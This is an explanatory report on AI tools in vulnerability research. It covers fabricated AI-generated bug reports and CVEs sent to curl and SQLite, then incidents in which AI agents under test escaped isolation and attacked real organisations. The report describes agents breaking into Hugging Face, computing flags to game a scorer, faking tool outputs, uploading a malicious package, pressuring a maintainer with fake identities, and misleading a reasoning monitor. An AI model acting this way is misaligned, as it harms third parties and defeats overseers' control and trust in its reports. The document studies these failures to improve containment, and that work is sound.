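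There is less outside evidence about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that has found many flaws in production software. According to Shakevsky and colleagues, Anthropic spent $20,000 running it about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, and hired security experts to check its reports by hand before disclosing them. Antiproof later reproduced two of the Mythos findings, one in OpenBSD and one in FreeBSD. This is evidence that those two flaws are real, but it doesn't show what share of the model's other reports could be reproduced in the same way.

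## What happens when unchecked attacks reach software maintainers?

The false exploits in *PoC-Gym* did little damage because the researchers who ran the agents also checked the exploits. When someone sends an LLM's claim to a software project without checking it, the maintainers have to check it.

The best public record of this problem comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated thirty billion installations, but only a small team handles its security reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, regularly publishes figures on those reports. Until early 2026, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. In *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, posted under the name bagder, Stenberg counted 520 reports. The team had confirmed 78 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and classed another 104 as bugs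 that weren't vulnerabilities. It had marked only 11 as "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated text. Most reports therefore did not describe a vulnerability even before such text became common, so 15% is the baseline for judging later figures.

### Reports with invented evidence

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, analyzes one fabricated report about curl. It named a faulty function that did not exist and described a crash that did not happen. It also included a made-up session in gdb, a tool that developers use to inspect crashes, showing the contents of the processor's registers. Two other reports, mentioned in a weekly email (Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*), came with code that was supposed to reproduce a flaw in curl but did not use curl at all.

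A debugger session in a bug report used to be decent evidence that the sender had at least run the program. An LLM can write one without running anything, so the maintainer has to try to reproduce the crash before rejecting the report. Stenberg complained as early as January 2024 that better-looking reports took longer to dismiss, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026).

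In May 2025, Stenberg announced that curl would immediately ban anyone who sent such a report. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his weblog, he said the project had not yet seen a single valid report made with AI help. That changed within months. The September email that complained about the useless code also praised several accurate and detailed reports, most of them from one researcher, Joshua Rogers. According to Stenberg's weekly email of October 17, 2025, the team had by then worked through 809 possible issues listed by two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, and had fixed about 15% of them, or roughly 120. Most of the tools' suggestions led to no fix, and the 15% includes problems of any kind, not only vulnerabilities.

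### The end of curl's bounty

The public reports got worse over the same period. In earlier years, the team had confirmed more than 15% of bounty submissions as vulnerabilities. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, according to Stenberg's explanation of the bounty's end. In one week that December, curl received twelve submissions through HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 20, 2025. The next week it received nine and confirmed one, and the longest report was 736 lines long, according to his December 27 email.

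In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. ITPro reported that some described real bugs but none a vulnerability. Stenberg ended the bounty on 1 February to remove the incentive for badly researched reports. He also moved the reporting process to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, but found its tools unsuitable. He returned to HackerOne in March, still without payments.

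In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that fabricated reports had stopped being a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15% or 16%, and reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. Almost all of them seemed to involve AI. Reporters rarely said so, so Stenberg inferred it from the wording and from very detailed duplicates.

The payments ended at about the time the tools improved, so either change could explain the better reports. Stenberg mostly credits the tools. He told Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, that HackerOne had done almost nothing new and that many projects outside HackerOne had seen the same change. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend in his informal poll. The respondents chose to answer, so the poll can't show how common the change was,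 but it makes a cause specific to curl less likely. Ending the payments may still have helped, since Apple, which has kept its bounty, was limiting submissions that summer because of a flood of AI-generated claims.

### Bugs mistaken for vulnerabilities

A bug is any error in a program. It is a vulnerability only if an attacker could use it to do something they shouldn't be able to do. AI-assisted reports now seem to label ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities more often than they describe bugs that don't exist.

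One dispute at curl shows how much work the distinction can cause. The program sometimes accepted the wrong security certificate for a web address that began with a dot, such as "https://.example.com/". The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so an attack would have needed an unusual set-up and probably someone with local access. The team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and decided that it didn't deserve a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE catalogue. According to Stenberg, MITRE asked curl in February, May and June 2026 to explain its decision, and agreed with it on 24 June, more than six months after the fix.

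Scans by strong models have a similar problem. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl's source code by Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one, with low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false alarms among them.

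In November 2026, a larger batch arrived from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for flaws. It claimed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg published the team's verdicts, which can be compared with the earlier figures:

| Reports | Total | Vulnerabilities | Other bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty | 520 | 78 (15%) | 104 (20%) | 338 (65%) |
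| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

OSS Scanner correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 cases, but it was right to call the problem a vulnerability in only five. The other four cases were false alarms, and one was dangerous because OSS Scanner recommended replacing correct code with a version that contained the flaw it warned about.

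Ordinary reports to curl fell between these extremes. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of them described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. If the share confirmed as vulnerabilities stayed near its April level of 15% or 16%, about four in ten reports fell into neither group. Hardly any of those were fabricated by then, so they were probably duplicates, misunderstandings or descriptions of documented behaviour.

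Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability also depends on policy. The curl team had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have classed some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Maintainers have a reason to be strict, since every CVE creates work for them. But the curl team discusses these cases in public, where anyone can object, and MITRE sided with it in the one dispute described here.

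A scanner can still be useful when few of its reports are confirmed. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. Under conditions that would be hard to meet, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Tong's report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.

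### Fabricated entries in the CVE catalogue

Curl can reject a bad report before it goes any further because it has the authority to assign its own CVEs. SQLite, a small database engine built into many other programs, doesn't have that authority. In late July 2026, a newly created GitHub account published several dozen security advisories, many of them about SQLite. MITRE assigned CVE numbers on request, and some entries appeared in the public catalogue that week.

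The entries then received severity scores, which run from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) listed scores of up to 9.8, and a team at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, agreed with its ratings. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, first gave one apparently nonexistent flaw a 10.0, then lowered it a day later to 7.6, which is still a high score.

*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how the security firm JFrog tested six of the entries. According to each entry, SQLite used memory after releasing it, an error that can sometimes let an attacker take control of a program. JFrog compared each advisory with SQLite's source code, then compiled the official releases in isolated containers and ran the supplied PoCs with a memory-error detector enabled.

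| Entry | Score | Error in the advisory | Result of the PoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | names a function that the cited version lacks | ran without a crash |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | describes a fix that nobody made | failed as invalid SQL |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | cites lines of unrelated code | ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | names a function that the cited version lacks | failed on malformed data |
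| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | cites lines 3555 and 3575 of a 2,706-line file | failed on malformed data |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | gives a function the wrong number of arguments | ran normally |

The failed PoCs are only weak evidence that the advisories are false, since PoCs for real flaws often fail too. A missing function is stronger evidence, although it shows only that the advisory is wrong about that version. Berger also explains that the mechanism described in the first entry couldn't work, because the operation that supposedly releases memory only recycles a list of numbers. The evidence that an LLM wrote the advisories is weaker, since it comes from GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. Whether an LLM wrote an advisory is also a separate question from whether the advisory is false, because a person can invent a function and an LLM can describe a real flaw.

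Press reports made a larger claim. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* says that JFrog found 54 fabrications among the account's 55 advisories. Berger's article is less consistent. It opens by saying that JFrog believes all but one of the other entries are also LLM inventions, but near the end it says that an audit of all 55 found 54 complete fabrications and one real bug with unverified details. It shows tests for only the six entries in the table, so the figure of 54 is JFrog's judgement.

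Other people's checks make that judgement plausible. Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, wrote on 29 July in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that a random sample had not turned up a valid entry. He added that the Linux company SUSE had run many of the entries through Claude, which also classified them as fabricated, though this is one language model's assessment of text that another probably generated.

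MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*). If so, it also rejected the advisory that Berger thinks described a real bug, so the rejection doesn't confirm the count of 54. Hipp said on 4 August that the false entries were gone and that MITRE had never contacted SQLite's developers about them.

The false entries got so far because nobody had to reproduce a flaw at any stage. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, calls CVE assignment an "honor system". Organisations that assign CVE numbers for other people's software trust the person who asks, partly because they lack the money or equipment to check. Experts at the US standards agency NIST, which runs the NVD, used to examine entries by hand, but a surge of submissions led them to pause most of that work in February 2024. The Next Web puts the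 backlog at more than 27,000 entries by the end of 2025.

SQLite could apply for the authority to assign its own CVEs, as curl did. When someone on the project's forum suggested it, Hipp replied that the procedure was more bureaucracy than he wanted.

### What it costs to refute a claim

Berger told The Next Web that producing a convincing fake report now takes almost no effort, but checking one is as much work as ever. Someone still has to read the source code, build the right version and run the PoC. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per report for curl.

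His slides also quote an example from the security firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them, at 30 minutes of an engineer's time each, came to $128,000. Each finding cost about 9 cents to generate and $36 to review, roughly 400 times as much. Contrast Security seems to have assumed the 30 minutes rather than measured it, and the figure is low by curl's standards.

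The cost of finding a real vulnerability among the reports also depends on how many are real. If checking a report takes h hours and a share q of reports are real, then

hours of checking per real vulnerability = h / q.

If each report takes four hours to check, maintainers need about 27 hours to find one real report when 15% of reports are real, and 80 hours when 5% are. The time curl's maintainers needed per real report tripled in this way in 2025, assuming that the average report took the same time to check.

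Reports with fewer invented details can also take longer to check. A maintainer can refute an invented function with a quick search, but showing that a real piece of code is harmless takes much longer, because the maintainer has to consider every way an attacker might reach it. According to Stenberg, better reports take more time, although the fix itself is usually quick.

Some of the work falls on people who never see the report. Stenberg points out that every curl CVE leads security teams around the world to check their systems and install updates. A false CVE can cause the same work needlessly. Berger warns that an AI agent told to fix a fabricated flaw might look for a function that doesn't exist and then change working code. He gives no example of this happening, but OSS Scanner's backwards recommendation to curl shows how a confidently worded report could lead to a harmful patch.

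### GitHub's proof requirement and Apple's cap

Companies that receive many reports have begun to require senders to do more of the checking. In May 2026, GitHub said that submissions must include a working proof of concept that demonstrates concrete security impact, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. People who use AI tools must validate the findings before they submit them. GitHub will also close reports in categories it has already ruled out, which may lower the sender's reputation score on HackerOne.

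The PoC requirement should stop reports that describe only a theoretical attack. It is less effective against fabricated reports, because an LLM can also write a PoC. All six SQLite advisories that JFrog tested came with one. The PoCs did make the advisories easier to refute, since three failed before they reached the supposedly faulty code. But somebody still had to run them, and a false PoC doesn't always fail, as *PoC-Gym* showed.

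Apple instead limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. Drawing on the *Financial Times*, Sims explains in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that anyone who reaches the cap has to wait 30 days before filing again but can ask for a higher limit.

The cap soon delayed the report of a real exploit. Bynario, a security firm with seven researchers, had reported eight exploits to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks. When it tried to report five of them, the new system blocked the reports. One of the five used an old password method in macOS Screen Sharing. Someone who had already logged in to view the screen could read protected files and then take full control of the computer. Sims puts the exploit's black-market value at up to $200,000. Apple later contacted Bynario, and the flaw now has a CVE number.

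A cap on the number of reports applies equally to 50 real exploits and 50 invented ones. It also restricts a researcher with an established name more than someone who can open a new account, as the publisher of the SQLite advisories did. A limit that rose with a researcher's share of correct past reports would avoid some of these problems, but newcomers could submit few reports.

Slow handling may also drive good researchers away. Shubham Shah, a co-founder of the security company Assetnote, told Help Net Security that organisations now take much longer to review legitimate reports. He no longer expects to send original research to some programmes he has helped for a decade.

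### Fewer inventions, more reports

There is good evidence that fabrication has become rare at curl. Stenberg had been one of the harshest critics of AI-written reports, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate their improvement, and by autumn he was arguing with people who told him to ignore such reports. The evidence for software in general is weaker. GitHub was still receiving many unproven claims in May, and the SQLite entries appeared in July. Better tools help people who use them to test claims, but they don't stop anyone from publishing whatever a chatbot writes.

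Meanwhile the number of reports has kept growing. In May 2026, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024 and twice that of 2025, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Combined with the confirmed rates, this gives a rough picture of the team's work for every 100 reports that it received in 2024:

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | All other reports |
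|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | about 15 | about 85 |
| 2025 | 200 to 250 | at most 10 to 12 | at least 190 |
| Spring 2026 | 400 to 500 | 60 to 80 | 340 to 425 |

The share of reports that were confirmed was the same in 2026 as in 2024, but the team received at least four times as many reports, both confirmed and unconfirmed. Users benefit from the additional confirmed reports because the team can fix those vulnerabilities. By November, the curl team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, well above the roughly 50 Stenberg had predicted in April. However, most are minor. Stenberg says the models often find strange combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use.

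Duplicate reports add work without adding information. Help Net Security reported that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, said its security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Two reports from the same tool don't independently confirm a flaw, since both may repeat the tool's mistake. When the flaw is real, though, duplicates suggest that attackers could find it just as easily. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-management program HAProxy, concludes that there is little point in keeping such flaws secret while developers prepare a fix, because someone else may publish them the next day, according to Elektroniktidningen.

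Curl's maintainers eventually stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The team had time for other work again, and no emergency arose. They expected many saved-up reports in August, but the first week brought only seven, one of which described a real, low-severity vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of August 8, 2026. The pause was still risky, because if Tong had found the upload flaw in July instead of September, curl would have turned the report away for up to a month.

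Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report all but its most serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit minor flaws before a corrected version comes out.

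## Is it safe to run an attack generator and to publish its attacks?

A false report wastes a maintainer's time, but a working attack can do direct damage, either because the agent that wrote it uses it on a system outside the test or because someone copies it after publication. These two risks need different precautions. A sealed test environment can't prevent people from copying an exploit once researchers post it online, and a generator that is kept secret can still attack a stranger's server during a test.

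In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked real systems. To measure the models' full ability, all three had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access. The rates of misbehaviour in these tests are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but they are more relevant to security researchers, who often run attack generators in similar conditions.

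### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified software vulnerability and return a flag, a secret value that serves as proof. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent should have worked alone, without internet access.

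That isolation depended on a shared server running JFrog's Artifactory, through which the agents could install software packages. The server connected environments that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Agents used it to leave messages for one another, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked passwords and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

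According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. Outside Hugging Face, they used a customer's account on another service and took control of a container that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

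OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents in a training run reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and an internal team noticed such access around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about ExploitGym agents scanning the network, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity made the Artifactory server unavailable, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, reported the flaw to JFrog and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again because the rebuilt server had other flaws and still connected them to the outside.

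On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The choice of tasks contributed too. The 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests included 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Some are probably impossible, because the specified flaw can't be exploited in the way the task requires. An agent trained to keep trying will run out of approaches that the rules allow on such a task.

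OpenAI afterwards blocked ExploitGym and stopped all training and use of the research model. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers. Another system monitors the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI later reported that many training and evaluation runs of its newer Astra models remained paused until it could move them to stricter environments.

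### What the break-in did to the test

The same run also shows how a containment failure can spoil a result. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

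OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a universal cheat in less than four hours. They had worked out the formula that ExploitGym uses to generate its flags, so they could compute the flag for any task without exploiting anything.

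The agents mostly chose not to submit these flags. They had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without breaking in. OpenAI's version made no such check, and METR believes that a computed flag would have passed. An oracle based on a secret is sound only if the agent can't get the secret without breaking in, and here it could. Anyone who treated the score as a measure of exploit-writing ability would have been relying on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer checked their transcripts.

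The score could also have been too low. Some agents risked their own tasks in experiments to gather information for the others, and several crashed their runs. In the results, a crashed run would look like a failure to write an exploit. Agents with the same task also formed teams, so their attempts lacked the independence that any-of-K estimates and the 3/n bound require.

Even the transcripts were not fully reliable, because METR found that at least 96 of them, about 7%, contained tool outputs that an agent had faked. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the "SPOOFTEST" example, unless the graders use a different record from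 the one METR received.

METR's account is limited because OpenAI chose the period under investigation, could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says it disclosed any important omissions. There was so much text that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The finding about the agents' motive is still fairly strong, because it fits both the messages and the work the agents were doing before they turned to Hugging Face.

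### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found six in which a Claude model had attacked real organisations. A seventh came to light in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. All seven took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed first, that partner was the security firm Irregular.

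In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a flag from a machine belonging to a fictional company. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so these models didn't have to break out to reach the internet. The prompt also set no limit on where they could look for the flag.

The most damaging case involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company had the same name as a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company's systems. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target was real but continued the attack.

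Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application before it stopped. The case found in August happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

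Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is little evidence of what a model does once the connection is open, because a run in a properly sealed environment could not have produced an incident however the model was inclined to behave. Victims also can't be relied on to raise the alarm. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

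Anthropic now attributes the behaviour in the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It has withdrawn its first explanation, that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models because the models had believed they were in a simulation. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single outputs from the incident were also much more likely to recognise them as coming from real systems.

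In the first account, Anthropic pointed out that its most recent model stopped on its own once it concluded that the target was real. When researchers resampled that run, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky. In a simulated copy of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to predict how they would behave on the real internet.

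### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's case involved no failure of isolation, because its researchers had left the internet connected so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. They were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, and ran seven models 122 times in total. The prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, according to OpenAI, but it didn't explain what the agents could use the internet for.

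AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The gap between the first two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and account details on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

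That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because people were careful. The activity began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour.

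In some runs, an error in the prompt made the task appear impossible to complete within scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the error can't fully explain their behavior. AISI acknowledges in its technical paper, quoted by Willison, that it is unclear how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI has since begun adding finer network controls, monitoring that can stop a run, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

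### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Testers can study this behaviour more safely by simulating the outside world as well, but the result depends heavily on the test. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, OpenAI claims that in one of its evaluations GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0%. Socket contrasts this with outside evaluations in which Astra created fake identities and attacked simulated maintainers.

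The two findings are compatible, because a model may stay within scope in one set-up and leave it in another. The 0% rate covers only the tasks in OpenAI's evaluation, so it doesn't show that Astra is safe to run without isolation.

Results also depend on whether testers count attempted attacks or completed ones, because a more capable model can be more dangerous even if it tries to leave the scope less often. Suppose an older model tries in 40% of runs and succeeds in one attempt out of six, while a newer model tries in only 30% of runs but succeeds nearly every time. The older model would complete an attack in about 7% of runs, and the newer one in almost 30%. OpenAI's system card for Astra also warns that a model may notice that it is being tested, which would limit what any of these simulations can show.

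### Rules for isolation and scope

Rare behaviour becomes likely when testers run an agent many times. If an agent leaves its scope once in 10,000 runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 30,000 runs is 95%. So a tester can't rely on a small trial to show that the agent will stay in scope over many runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These organisations must run cyber evaluations without internet access by default and verify before each evaluation that there is no access. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. The prompt must define the scope, and a monitor should end any run that goes outside it. The table compares four of these rules with the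 real incidents.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified lack of internet access | not enough, since agents exploited unknown flaws | would have prevented the incidents | ruled out by the test's design |
| Solvable tasks | would probably have reduced cheating | might have helped where agents couldn't reach the target | might have helped in some runs |
| Written scope | doubtful, since agents knew they were out of scope | might have helped | might have helped |
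| Live monitoring | could have given more than a day's warning | new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour | could have stopped the runs sooner |

Anthropic now asks testers to state the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the network ("You do not have internet access"). The claim can be false, as it was in all of Anthropic's cases, and a model that finds a working connection may then treat what it reaches as part of the simulation. The instruction applies whether or not there is a connection. But it isn't sufficient by itself, since many of OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway.

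Monitoring can also miss incidents. Anthropic replayed its incidents through monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. Network traffic is harder to misinterpret in this way, and it is what alerted AISI. A tester should therefore have at least one alarm that doesn't depend on what the agent writes.

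Some precautions take little effort. The January incident suggests that testers should give an agent a way to report that it can't finish a task. They should also avoid naming a fictional target after a real company, and remove anything an agent leaves behind, such as accounts, stored passwords or messages. On 19 July, agents running on another OpenAI model found material from the earlier attack in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator control.

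The production safeguards also seem to help. OpenAI built a test of whether agents on ExploitGym compromise infrastructure, and found that its commercial set-up could reduce the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the cyber classifiers in Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked its first three incidents. But researchers can't simply leave these safeguards on, because they also block the attacks the test is meant to measure.

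### What publication gives to attackers and defenders

Researchers have good reasons to publish their attacks. Without the text of an attack, nobody else can check whether it worked or whether a fix stops it. Zou and colleagues published GCG in full because they thought the method was simple and that any determined team would eventually discover it. Before publishing, they told the companies behind the closed models. They expected some of their printed examples to stop working, but said it was unclear how to solve the underlying problem.

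The events of July are some evidence that openness helps defenders. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic began its review two days later and had found three incidents by the 24th, one of them from April. In this case, though, the useful information was that agents had escaped and attacked a third party, and Anthropic didn't need a working exploit to know what to look for.

There is also evidence that publication helps attackers. In the 19 July activity, OpenAI's agents noticed that the machine they were on had a recently published Linux flaw. They downloaded a public exploit for it, adapted it and gained full control of the machine. The public exploit saved them most of the work. Defenders could have used the same information to fix the machine first but hadn't, and they have less time to do so when agents can adapt an exploit quickly.

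Publishing a test can also weaken it. ExploitGym's agents learned about the scorer from the benchmark's paper and computed the flags using a default setting. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen a public exploit benchmark during training, so it built an internal one from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Keeping the benchmark internal protects the measurement, but people outside the company can't rerun it.

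The risk of publication depends on what researchers release. An exploit becomes much less useful to attackers once users have installed a fix. A jailbreak is harder to fix, because a developer may block the published prompt while the model remains vulnerable to variants of it. A trained generator is riskier still, because it can write new attacks after the old ones stop working. OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-Red internal makes sense for these reasons, although it makes the company's results hard to check.

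A compromise is to publish the method, the counts and a sample of the attacks, and give the full set to people who need to verify it. Anthropic did something similar with its incidents. It released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study, but in July it held back the rest to protect the organisations involved.

### How long to keep a flaw secret

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and waits for a fix before publishing the details. OpenAI did this with the flaws its agents had found in Artifactory. OpenAI and Artifactory's developer reproduced the problems and tested the patches together, which benefits everyone else who uses the software. OpenAI is also reporting two previously unknown flaws that Astra discovered and used during the V8 tests.

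The case for waiting assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. If others find it at an average rate of r per day, the chance that someone does so within T days is

1 − e^(−rT).

For a wait of 90 days, this is about 9% with r = 0.1% and 59% with r = 1%. The higher rate may be getting more common as many people run the same models on the same code, which is why some maintainers already see less point in secrecy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in widely used software and mobile systems. Another tester with access to Astra could presumably find the same flaws.

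A higher r is a reason to shorten the wait, but not to publish a working exploit at once. Users need time to install a fix, and attackers can use the exploit against anyone who hasn't installed it. The finder can release the fix and a description of the risk first and the exploit later. An LLM may be able to reconstruct the exploit from the fix, so the delay gives users some protection but doesn't guarantee their safety.

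Prompt injections and jailbreaks fit this process less well. The same attack may work on models from several companies, so the finder has to decide whom to tell, and each company may need to retrain its model instead of changing a few lines of code. The affected models may never all become resistant, so a fixed deadline seems more sensible, with enough time for developers to add a filter or limit what the model can do.

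### Restricted access

Companies can also limit who uses a strong generator. Anthropic offers the public Fable 5 with cyber classifiers and provides selected partners with Mythos 5, which runs without them. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, including requests that could serve either attack or defence.

These measures can stop a model from helping with a particular request, but it is much less certain that they reduce real attacks. The developers' best evidence comes from replaying their own agents' transcripts through the safeguards, but a human attacker who is refused can rephrase the request or switch to another model. Legitimate testers do the same, as Dreadnode did when it chose a model less likely to refuse for its agent. Even so, a restriction may be worth having if the other models are noticeably weaker.

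Restricting access does little to prevent accidents. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened within the small group allowed to use the models without safeguards. Anthropic's rules for its testing partners address this, and it makes sense to require isolation for such access as well as to consider the user's identity and purpose.

Safeguards against misuse can also harm independent researchers, whose requests look much like an attacker's. Suppose that 1% of the people who ask for exploits are criminals, and that a company flags 90% of the criminals and 5% of everyone else. About 85% of the people it flags would then be legitimate. Broader refusals can mean that a researcher's test measures which attacks the generator will write instead of how well the target resists them. Providers may also suspend researchers' accounts, as He and colleagues noted, which can end a study before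 it has enough attempts to support any conclusion. A company could reduce this harm by explaining its decisions and offering a quick way to appeal.

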